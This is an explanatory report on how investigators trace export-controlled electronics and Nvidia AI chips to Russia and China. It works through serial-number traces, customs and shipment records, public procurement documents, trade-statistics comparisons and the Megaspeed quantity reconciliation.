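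Researchers disagree about how far manufacturers can be excused. Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Action from Semiconductor Companies is Long Overdue*, agreed that companies cannot properly check buyers through existing networks of distributors and resellers, but blamed manufacturers for building those networks and proposed fining companies even for inadvertent exports. Some manufacturers do act on what they learn. The Swiss company u-blox told reporters that it blacklists customers found to have passed its products to Russia. According to a statement on the Ukrainian president's website, a Dutch company's parts disappeared from Shahed drones thanks to cooperation with manufacturers and law enforcement.

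Campaigners have tried to put pressure on companies by publishing which ones reply to their letters. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, wrote to 224 companies that a study by the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research body, and a sanctions working group had linked to parts in Russian weapons. It received 54 responses, or 24 percent, and named every company in *Products of over 250 Western companies repeatedly found in Russian weapons*. Nvidia, Micron and Texas Instruments responded, while Samsung, Broadcom and AMD did not.

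Such lists show which companies comment publicly, which is a poor guide to whether they cooperate with traces. AMD is listed as a non-responder but testified that it answers nearly every trace request. Qorvo, Gumstix and NXP did not respond to that inquiry but did respond to the same organisation's similar inquiry about parts in Orlan drones, published as *Hundreds of Western components found in Russian Orlan drones used against Ukraine*. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics responded to both. But when the Kyiv Independent sent it images of a February 2026 microcontroller from the Geran-4, it described its compliance programme and did not address the chip.

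Even a company that answers fully may not know the buyer. Ukrainian intelligence recovered eight SIM cards from Russian drones, and the Lithuanian operator Tele2 confirmed to reporters that someone had bought and activated them in 2024. Lithuania did not yet require buyers of prepaid cards to show identification, so the trace ended there.

### The servers in Shanghai

AI servers should be easier to trace than diodes. Each server is expensive and has its own serial number, and its maker usually keeps warranty records. The maker can therefore look up a server and name one buyer instead of 50, so an investigator needs no overlap calculation. But the serial number is harder to get, because the machine is inside a private data centre.

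Bloomberg found serial numbers in loan documents. Chinese law requires companies to enter certain details of their financing contracts in a database run by the central bank's credit agency. In January 2025, Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng offered 193 servers in a Shanghai data centre as security for financing, according to El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026), the Spanish version of Bloomberg's report. The documents valued the servers at 485 million yuan ($73 million), or about $378,000 each. The businesswoman Alice Huang created the borrower's parent, Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, and later founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over alleged chip smuggling.

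Of the 193 servers, 22 were Dell machines with Nvidia H800 processors and 52 were Super Micro machines with H100 or H200 processors. Gigabyte of Taiwan made the other 119, and the documents did not specify their chips, according to Denar.mk's *Забранетите чипови на Nvidia завршија во Шангај*. Exporting any of the three Nvidia models to China requires a US licence, and the H800 has needed one since 2023.

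The reporters then used the Dell serial numbers to identify the buyer, as CAR does with a trace request. They gave the numbers to a person familiar with the transaction, who confirmed that Dell had sold the machines to Aperia, a Singapore company that was then an official Nvidia cloud partner. Dell did not publicly confirm the sale, but said it had stopped all sales and support to Aperia International in February 2025 because of concerns about unauthorised diversion. Aperia has denied wrongdoing.

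Super Micro also received the serial numbers of its machines but did not answer when asked who had first bought them and when. It said that it had sold the servers in compliance with US export law and had not sold Nvidia chips to any of the Chinese companies linked to the site. Both statements could be true even if a lawful customer later resold the machines to China, so they do not help trace the servers.

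Later in November Bloomberg found a newer machine in the filings for the same data centre, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Blackwell Tech Used At China Site Tied To Alice Huang*. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. The reporters entered its serial number into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched the rack. Gigabyte declined to disclose the original buyer or the date of sale, citing company policy. Another company at the site had listed 32 H200 servers under model names with a Gigabyte prefix but left out the serial numbers, so the reporters could not look them up in the database.

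The warranty database showed that Gigabyte made the rack without requiring the company's help, but the buyer's identity was still in Gigabyte's sales records, which the company could decline to check. The Dell servers are the only machines in these filings whose first buyer has been publicly reported, and that information came from an anonymous source.

### What the serial match proves

Dell's sales record links 22 serial numbers to Aperia, and the Shanghai filing lists the same 22 among a borrower's assets. A borrower who invented serial numbers would be very unlikely to produce 22 that all belonged to one Dell customer. This borrower supplied the numbers to obtain financing and had no obvious reason to invent a link to Singapore. The simplest explanation is that machines Dell sold to Aperia were in Shanghai by January 2025.

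That conclusion assumes that the anonymous person read Dell's records correctly and that the labels were on the right machines. US prosecutors in a case over Super Micro servers say people moved serial labels from one machine to another. A server's serial number also doesn't identify the processors inside, because an owner can replace them. An inspector could check all this in an hour by opening the servers and reading the numbers on the boards.

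The table separates the links in the chain.

| Link | Public evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Dell sold the servers to Aperia | Serial numbers, confirmed by an anonymous person | Date of sale |
| Aperia passed them on | None for these 22 machines | Buyer, price, and whether Aperia knew the destination |
| Someone took them to China | Their listing in Shanghai | Carrier, route, date, and whether a licence existed |
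| A Shanghai company held them in January 2025 | The borrower's own filing | Whether they are still there, and who uses them |

The missing dates matter under US export law because a server with H800 chips could have reached China legally before the 2023 restriction but would have needed a licence afterward. The filing also does not connect Alice Huang to the purchase. She gave up her shares in Shanghai Longteng in 2017, and a woman whom the news site The Information identified as her sister held the majority until January 2026. El Financiero notes that the records do not show how the company obtained the chips or whether she took part.

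Sales records can also mislead because a buyer's address may be far from the place of delivery. The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter. But a Singapore minister told parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. An investigator who relied on invoices to locate the chips would have placed a large share of them in the wrong country.

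Prosecutors in Singapore allege that Aperia also lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia group company would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. If the charges are true, the suppliers' files correctly identified the buyer but not the end user.

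The Singapore case may supply the next link in the chain of sales. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies where Shi held senior posts. They allege that the companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). The charges are for money laundering, because prosecutors allege that the servers were the proceeds of fraud by Aperia. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors do not need to prove that any server reached China. The home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the servers in the case had gone to Malaysia and that it was unclear whether they had stayed there.

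The 917 machines were worth more than $100 million in total, and the authorities do not claim that all of them contained Nvidia chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the total was close to $100 million, the machines were worth about $109,000 each on average, less than a third of the average value in the Shanghai filing, so many may have been cheaper machines. Nobody has publicly shown whether the 22 Dell servers were among them. Investigators could find out by comparing the serial numbers in the 41 transactions with those in the Shanghai filing. A match would identify the company that bought the machines from Aperia, and investigators would then need to find out who bought them from that company. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

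## Customs records, company registers and public tenders

When no company will look up a serial number, as one did for the Shanghai trace, investigators can use documents that governments collect for their own purposes. Exporters and importers file papers at each border, companies register with a public authority, and public bodies in many countries publish what they intend to buy. Anyone can search many of these documents without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. They cover far more trade than trace requests do, but the shipper supplies most of the information in them, and they seldom identify an individual machine.

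### What a shipment record contains

Sea carriers issue a bill of lading, which describes the goods and names the parties. The equivalent for air freight is an air waybill. The exporter, or a freight forwarder that arranges the transport, also files a customs declaration, and the importer files another on arrival. Data companies collect these documents, standardise the names and sell access. One of them, Sayari (2025), offered more than a billion records from over 70 jurisdictions, mostly derived from bills of lading.

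A full record lists the shipper, who sends the goods, and the consignee, who is due to receive them. It also gives a description of the goods, their HS code, quantity and value, and the countries of departure and arrival. Some records add a notify party, whom the carrier tells when the cargo arrives. This field is worth checking because a freight forwarder may appear as the consignee while the notify party is the real customer.

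Few countries publish complete customs records. The United States sells data from the manifests, or cargo lists, of arriving ships. The governing rule, eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, lists 22 fields, including the parties' names and addresses and the cargo's description and weight, but not its HS code or value. An investigator can therefore learn that a company received two tonnes of "computer parts" but not what they cost.

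### Whose records an outsider can read

Ship manifests are the only cargo lists that US law opens to the public. The data companies Panjiva and ImportGenius sued to get aircraft manifests, but a federal appeals court ruled against them, according to Justia's *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020). This matters a great deal for AI servers, which are valuable enough to travel by air.

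A company can also have its name removed from the ship data for two years at a time without showing that publication would harm it. International Trade Today reported that an online tool cut the time these requests take from 60–90 days to as little as 24 hours. The public gets even less data on American exports. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that BIS, the customs agency and the Census Bureau can see the electronic filings for each export, but the public cannot.

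China does not make its shipment records public. TradeData.Pro's *How can I obtain trade data for countries like China* lists it with Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore among the countries that keep customs data confidential. ImportGenius sells data from India, Vietnam, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Turkey and Russia, among others, but not from China. Sayari and S&P Global's *Essential Supply Chain Intelligence Starts With Panjiva* both name China as a source. But S&P Global also takes data from carriers, so a record sold as Chinese may not come from Chinese customs, and a buyer should ask who first recorded it.

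When a country's customs records are closed, investigators usually use its trading partner's records instead. A shipment from Vietnam to China, for example, should appear in Vietnam's export data even though China's import data are closed. Malaysia's customs records are also closed, so an investigator tracing a shipment from Malaysia to China needs another source, such as a carrier's documents.

China publishes monthly totals by HS code. Carnegie Endowment (2024) used such totals to calculate that China was exporting more than $300 million a month of goods that Western governments consider most important for Russian weapons. These totals don't include company names, and neither does UN Comtrade, the United Nations database of national trade statistics, because official statisticians treat the identities of buyers and sellers as confidential.

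| Source | Company names | Product detail | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manifests of arriving ships | Yes, unless a company opts out | Description and weight | Air cargo, HS codes and values |
| US export filings | Officials only | Officials only | Closed to the public |
| Indian shipment records sold by data companies | Yes | Often model, quantity, HS code and value | Sales within India |
| Chinese customs statistics | No | Monthly totals by HS code | Individual shipments |
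| UN Comtrade | No | Totals by HS code | Countries that report late or not at all |

### Linking two shipments into a chain

In an October 2024 article carried by The Edge Malaysia, Bloomberg reporters used Indian records to trace AI servers from Malaysia through India to Russia. They found that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to two Russian trading companies between April and August. The records gave specifications for 998 of the servers, all with Nvidia H100 chips. The shipments were worth about $300 million, or roughly $260,000 a server.

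The reporters found in Indian corporate filings that Shreya had begun as a distributor of medicines and shared a Mumbai address with Hayers Infotech, a second exporter of technology to Russia. One of the Russian buyers, Main Chain, had existed only since January 2023, and its director had previously run a travel agency and a tour operator, both since dissolved. A shared address can be weak evidence, because hundreds of unrelated companies may be registered at one accountant's office, but the reporters visited Shreya's offices and saw a plaque for Hayers there.

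They then compared the servers imported into India with those sent to Russia. Indian import records for March to August listed 1,407 servers of the same model from Malaysia. Shipping documents gave Malaysia as the country of origin for at least 834 of the servers bound for Russia. The quantities and dates are consistent with this route, because India imported more of these servers than Shreya sent on, and the import figures begin a month before the exports.

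Customs records do not show how the hardware got from Dell to Shreya. The importer in the Indian records was Dell's subsidiary in India, and the supplier was Dell's Singapore branch. Customs does not record sales within India, and there could have been several resellers between Dell and Shreya. Dell said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and that it acts against partners who break its rules. Shreya's exports were legal in India, which has not joined the Western sanctions.

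Company names are harder to match across scripts. A Chinese company's legal name is in Chinese characters, and a clerk in Hanoi or Mumbai may enter a translation, a transliteration or an abbreviation. A company can also change its name, and a database may then list it as two companies. Registration numbers solve both problems, because a company normally keeps its number for life, but many shipment records leave them out. When the number is missing, analysts compare addresses, directors, telephone numbers and websites.

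In 2025 the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner traced two shipments of Nvidia A100 processors, one of 8 and one of 16, that Etron Vietnam Technologies sent to Elb International in Hong Kong in July and October 2024. An electronics trade association linked the Vietnamese company to a website whose pages matched those of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a manufacturer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. The Hong Kong register confirmed that Elb had existed since 2019, and a press article identified it as a Suzhou Etron subsidiary. Suzhou Etron's annual report would be better evidence that Elb is a subsidiary, because listed companies have to disclose their main subsidiaries.

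The group had less success with two consignments that left Malaysia for Chengdu in early 2025. The shipper was a freight forwarder, so the record did not identify the supplier. The group found nothing about the consignee, Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, except its address in a high-tech zone. The group suggested that the chips might have gone to a Huawei computing centre in the city, but based this only on the location.

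A match in product, quantity and date is stronger evidence when the shipment is unusual. Suppose companies import 200 consignments of one server model into a country each month, and one in ten contains eight units. An export of eight units will then match about 20 of the previous month's imports, so a match is very weak evidence. If only one consignment in a thousand contains 37 units, an export of 37 will match 0.2 imports by chance, on average. With 50 importers of similar size, the average number of chance matches with a particular importer is 0.004. A company name on both records is therefore stronger evidence than an exact date.

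### Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, applied these methods to restricted Nvidia chips on a larger scale. In 2024, its analysts had already noticed a Vietnamese company importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips. According to C4ADS, the company had also sent similar hardware to a consignee in Beijing.

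In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, that moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The analysts combined Southeast Asian trade data with company records and Chinese government documents, and counted only chips that a document named explicitly. They concluded that their figures almost certainly understate the trade.

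The shipments contained A100 and H100 processors and chips from the AD102 series, which Nvidia also uses in high-end gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International, were the dominant importers. ELB appears to be the company that All Eyes on Wagner had traced to Suzhou Etron. The two groups may have read the same records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

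Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls in April. If the total includes all of these chips, they make up 65 percent of the value of the 50 shipments. The geographical pattern may still hold, but the dollar figure is weak evidence about a typical year.

Some of the most valuable entries listed no freight, insurance or weight, and their declared values were round numbers. A forger might leave such gaps, but so might a clerk who fills in only the compulsory fields. Vietnam also has plants that test chips, so a processor may have a legitimate reason to travel there from Taiwan, though this explains the first leg better than the onward leg to Hong Kong. Trade data also do not include export licences, and Outlook India noted that the Indian government has not confirmed any comparable smuggling case involving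 India. C4ADS says only that restricted chips "likely" reach Chinese users through these routes.

Trade data capture a tiny part of the suspected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a median estimate that computing capacity equal to 660,000 H100 chips was smuggled to China through 2025. At $25,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy about 540 chips, less than 0.1% of that estimate.

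### Codes and descriptions that hide the goods

C4ADS could find only shipments whose shipping documents named the chip, because HS codes are too broad to identify one. An H100 can cross borders under heading 8542 as a loose chip, 8471 as part of a server, or 8473 for computer parts, where Nvidia classifies its accelerator boards. The US Court of International Trade also put cryptocurrency-mining boards with a graphics processor under 8473, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules*. An investigator who searches only one heading will miss shipments under the others, and each heading also covers large quantities of ordinary goods.

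Even the most detailed customs codes do not help much in identifying AI hardware. In March 2026 US customs classified Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, the rack of 72 processors that Bloomberg found in Shanghai, under a ten-digit code for "other" processing units (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, 2026). The same code could also cover a far cheaper machine.

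Taiwan's trade with Malaysia shows how broad customs categories can confuse public debate. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. But the customs heading, 8471, covers laptops and tablets as well as AI servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* pointed out. The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, described almost $2 billion of exports that month as graphics processing units, probably using the same figure. AI servers are the most likely explanation for the jump, but Malaysia was also building data centres very quickly, so even a correct count of servers would not show how many went on to China.

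If a record gives both value and quantity, the unit price can distinguish between types of goods. Shreya's shipments averaged $260,000 a machine, which rules out laptops. The check fails if the shipper mixes different goods in one consignment or declares a false value.

False descriptions cause more trouble than broad codes. On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipping papers described them as "computer components". The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reported that the servers had arrived by air and were due to go to another Asian country. The officers valued them at 52.9 million ringgit, or about $180,000 each. Customs has not said what value the shipper declared.

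Malaysia requires companies to give 30 days' notice before they export or tranship AI chips if they have reason to suspect a restricted use, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). Five days after finding the AI servers, the same customs office seized vape cartridges suspected of containing methamphetamine, hidden in computer casings and declared as "computer spare parts". A search for vague computer descriptions would have returned the AI servers, the suspected drug shipment and many genuine spare parts.

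On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the free trade zone, declared as electronic components and worth 49.5 million ringgit. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reported that officials suspected the network behind the June shipment. They linked it to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The two seizures with public details add up to 102 million, so either the other cases were small or the total is well above the announced figure.

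Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials declined to disclose the origin or destination of the October servers. The smuggling allegations have not been tested in court. In both cases officers identified the goods by opening the shipment, and a database search for "server" or "H100" would have missed them.

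Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness because people can forge papers and hide behind complicated company structures. They think the method works on its own only against violators of low to moderate sophistication. In their version, an auditor would take a random sample of chips and compare the export licence with the invoice, the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. The carrier generates the tracking data itself, so a shipper who falsifies an invoice would also have to deceive the carrier. Outsiders can do only a much weaker check, because trade databases rarely include tracking data or warehouse logs.

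### What public buyers ask for

Chinese universities, state laboratories and military units publish many of their purchases, and these documents often name the exact chip. They record purchases at the end of the supply chain, so an investigator can use them without knowing the route the chips took. For an investigation published in August 2024, C4ADS and The New York Times searched more than 100,000 procurement documents. They identified 12 state-affiliated bodies that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the United States imposed its controls in October 2022. Some were already on a US trade blacklist for supporting China's military modernisation.

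The later C4ADS study, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, covered contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. It also found that the chips were often a small part of large contracts for many products, and that regional resellers without a licence to sell Nvidia products often sold them.

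The value of a procurement document as evidence depends on the stage of the purchase. A tender notice shows that a buyer wanted a chip. An award notice names the winning supplier and usually the price, but the supplier may still fail to deliver or may substitute another model. An acceptance report would show that the goods had arrived, but buyers publish these less often.

C4ADS's examples come from different stages of procurement. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had awarded a contract for four A100 processors. C4ADS used corporate records to identify the supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, as a subsidiary of the state-linked group Tsinghua Unigroup, and found that it was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University had published a tender for two A800 processors and ten gaming cards but had not yet chosen a supplier.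 Minzu University's contract was for a facial recognition server, and C4ADS does not name a chip in its summary.

As with the H800 servers in Shanghai, even a completed purchase does not show whether the chip entered China before it needed a licence. The A100 began to need one in October 2022, and the A800 a year later. A contract for a newer chip that the United States never allowed into China would be much better evidence of a violation. Investigating the older chips would still require a serial number from the delivered machine.

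Military tenders have similar limits. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese military published over three years. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a military research laboratory asked for sixteen H100 processors to help model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. The researchers could not assess from the documents how much of this hardware the military uses. Many of the documents also require domestic technology.

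One request from July 2024 was for computing time on Nvidia V100 or A100 processors rather than for hardware. Because the buyer would never receive a chip, the deal could be found through a procurement search but not through shipment records. However, tenders cover only public buyers. China's private internet companies, which buy far more AI chips than its universities, do not have to publish their purchases.

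### Comparing two countries' statistics

Investigators can use national trade statistics to look for missing goods when no shipment records are available. Each trade between two countries should appear as an export in one country's figures and as an import in the other's. If the totals differ, some goods may have gone elsewhere. The import figure should be somewhat higher, though, because exporting countries usually report the price at the port of departure (FOB, or "free on board"), while importing countries usually report a price that includes insurance and freight (CIF).

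For example, country A reports exporting $100 million worth of servers to country B. If freight and insurance add 5 percent, B should report imports of $105 million. If B reports only $70 million, $35 million is unexplained.

This gap could have many innocent causes. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. B may leave goods in its free trade zones out of its import figures, or the exporter may have named B as the destination because the cargo changed planes there. The two customs services may put the same machine under different HS codes, convert currencies at different rates, or withhold a figure that would reveal one company's business. Freight may not be the assumed 5 percent. If the value of goods in transit rose by $12 million over the year, and $15 million of goods went into a free trade zone, $8 million of the gap would remain unexplained.

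Rules of origin alone can create a large gap between one country's export records and another's import records. American customs ruled that GB300 NVL72 racks assembled in Mexico by the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron come from Taiwan under its substantial transformation test, because the Taiwanese compute trays inside do the processing. Mexico would record the racks as exports to the United States, while American import figures based on that origin would count them as Taiwanese. A comparison of Mexican exports with American imports from Mexico would then show a large quantity of AI servers as missing, even though none had been diverted.

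An investigator can reduce these problems by comparing full years, adding the three headings together and checking free-zone statistics. The method still works best for broad totals. The National Academies' *Innovation, Global Value Chains, and Globalization Measurement* (2022) describes research by the economist James Tybout and his coauthors, who compared records of shipments leaving Colombia with the American records of their arrival. The two sets of records agreed more closely for the whole economy and for industries than for individual firms or transactions. Mismatches are therefore common at the level where an investigator would look for a smuggler. Matching figures do not rule out smuggling either, because the two sets will agree if a smuggler describes servers as "computer components" to both customs services.

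### When Russia's records closed

Researchers had used trade records to study chips going from China to Russia before C4ADS used them to study chips going to China. In 2024 Albright and Faragasso's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, reviewed more than 295,000 shipment records from May 2022 to the end of 2023 for its report *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia*. It selected four HS codes, all for integrated circuits, that cover the parts Russia needs most for its weapons, and found more than $1.5 billion in exports from Chinese to Russian companies.

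HS codes don't identify a chip's manufacturer, so the researchers took the brands from the product descriptions. The 17 leading Western brands, including Texas Instruments, Intel and Nvidia, accounted for nearly $476 million, or about a third of the total. The rest may include Chinese chips, smaller Western brands and entries with no brand. Some of the brands in the descriptions could also be false.

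The records were better evidence about the buyers. Of the 50 largest Russian importers, only 15 were under sanctions, and seven of those kept buying from Chinese firms after they were sanctioned. Sellers can also switch buyers. Bloomberg found that Shreya stopped selling to two Russian companies two months before the United States sanctioned them, then began selling to Main Chain. Searching the records for names on a sanctions list would have missed the sales to Main Chain.

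The KSE Institute's data ended on 1 January 2024. Russia had already stopped publishing its customs totals, and the shipment records that reached researchers unofficially became incomplete after 2023. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), the institute's study of Russia's critical military imports, therefore had to rely on other countries' reported exports to Russia.

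Those figures have gaps too. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of these goods in 2023, reports no product-level trade, and Kazakhstan's latest figures were from February 2024. When Risinger and his colleagues compared the statistics with older shipment records, they found that countries had under-reported their exports to Russia by much more than freight and insurance could explain. China and Hong Kong appeared to be important sources of the difference. Western exports to China are also so large that nobody could use the totals to detect the part that goes on to Russia.

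Even so, the totals can reveal unusual trade that shipment records then explain. Risinger and his colleagues found that Russia's monthly imports from India in one group of critical electronics rose from $1–10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. Shreya's $300 million in server exports between April and August probably explains much of the rise, since that group includes the servers' HS code. The researchers attributed the fall to an American warning to Indian banks, but the total would also have fallen if sellers had changed the route or the HS code.

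## Comparing what was bought with what can be found

Investigators can look for missing goods in one company's figures as well as in national trade statistics. This method, called quantity reconciliation, compares the number of processors a company has bought with the number it can account for, and it doesn't require serial numbers. If the company has bought far more processors than anyone can find at its sites, the rest are either somewhere nobody has looked or held by someone else.

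### The formula and who can fill it in

The calculation is a subtraction:

unexplained units = bought − installed − in stock − resold with proof − returned

Suppose a company bought 10,000 processors. It has 7,000 running in data centres and 1,500 in a warehouse, holds delivery papers for 800 that it resold, and sent 200 faulty ones back to the seller. That leaves 500 unexplained. If the company says it resold them, they stay unexplained until the new owner or a carrier confirms the delivery.

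| Term | Who has the figure | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | Seller, buyer, customs | Import records, where a data company sells them |
| Installed | Buyer, data centre operator | The site's size and power supply, but not the machines |
| In stock | Buyer, warehouse | Almost nothing |
| Resold with proof | Both parties to the sale | Exports, if customs records are open |
| Returned | Buyer, seller | Occasionally an export record |

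An outsider can estimate purchases but has to get most of the other figures, such as stock, resales and returns, from the company under suspicion or its suppliers. Leaving these out makes the gap between what was bought and what can be found look too large.

Small errors also matter, because the result is a difference between large numbers. If import records overstate the purchases in the example by 5 percent, that error alone accounts for all 500 missing units. The counts have to use the same date and unit. A server usually holds eight processors and a large rack 72, but a customs entry may list either as one item.

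### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

In December 2025 Bloomberg compared the Nvidia processors bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore company, with those that could be found. Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion from 2023 to November 2025. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. Both countries' customs records are closed, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the set is complete.

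Bloomberg reported, in a passage quoted by Epoch AI, that Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors across Megaspeed's sites. That is 50,000 fewer than the number imported, a shortfall of 37 percent. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the hardware in the warehouses made up the difference.

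The figures for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are harder to reconcile. More than half of the imported processors, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them in Megaspeed's data centres, leaving more than 60,000 unseen, which is more than the whole gap of 50,000. The figures are consistent if the 86,000 included some Blackwells in warehouses, or if Nvidia made the two counts at different times. If the 86,000 already included warehouses, stored chips cannot explain the gap, which makes it much more suspicious.

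Nvidia became more cautious in describing its count. In mid-November 2025 it said the processors its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. Because 86,000 out of 136,000 is not substantially all, Nvidia must have found more by then or started from a smaller total than the one in the customs records. It has not published its count or its total.

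Megaspeed also had a lawful reason to hold a large stock. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. The Trump administration scrapped that system, but a buyer who expected the system to take effect would have bought early and found data centre space later. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence that Megaspeed had sent chips to China illegally, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025).

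### Who owned Megaspeed and who paid

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath reports that 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang five months after the United States restricted advanced chips. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

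Company filings record the same handover. Huang left the board on 10 November 2023, the day Tan and another director, Kang Kai, joined, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. Kang left that December, but his name still appears in the filings of Megaspeed's overseas subsidiaries. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia says Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders.

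The US licence requirement depends partly on a buyer's ultimate parent. If Megaspeed's real owner were in China, its purchases could therefore have broken the rules even with every processor still in Malaysia, and a perfect count of the processors would not reveal the violation.

Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and later imported Nvidia hardware worth about 800 times that. Its customers' money probably paid for much of it. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026, so the payments are as consistent with a legitimate rental business as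 with a smuggling scheme.

Reuters later obtained internal Megaspeed documents, the kind of record an auditor would ask for. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the recorded imports. Exame's *Unidade da Alibaba aparece em acordos de US$ 13,3 bi* (2026) explains that the total includes amendments and overlapping transactions, so it cannot be read as completed sales. For example, one entry records a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and another a $1.52 billion order for 440. Both amended the same agreement and work out at about $3.45 million a system, so adding them may count some machines twice.

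The purchase orders are more useful for this comparison because they give quantities. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,362 servers with H100 processors for $578 million and 249 units with GB300 Blackwell chips for $804 million. At eight processors each, the servers would hold about 19,000. The GB300 units cost about $3.2 million each, which suggests they are racks of 72 processors and would add about 18,000. An approved order may never have led to a delivery, so an investigator could look for both orders in the customs data. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

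### What officials checked

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The New York Times reported that the investigation began after an official visited a Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments attributed the investigation to their monitoring for diversion, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Boxed machines count as stock in the formula, and an inspector who records their serial numbers can return later to check whether the buyer has installed them.

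According to the statement, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, which should have given them the seller's figure for Megaspeed's purchases. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges and did not identify the items involved.

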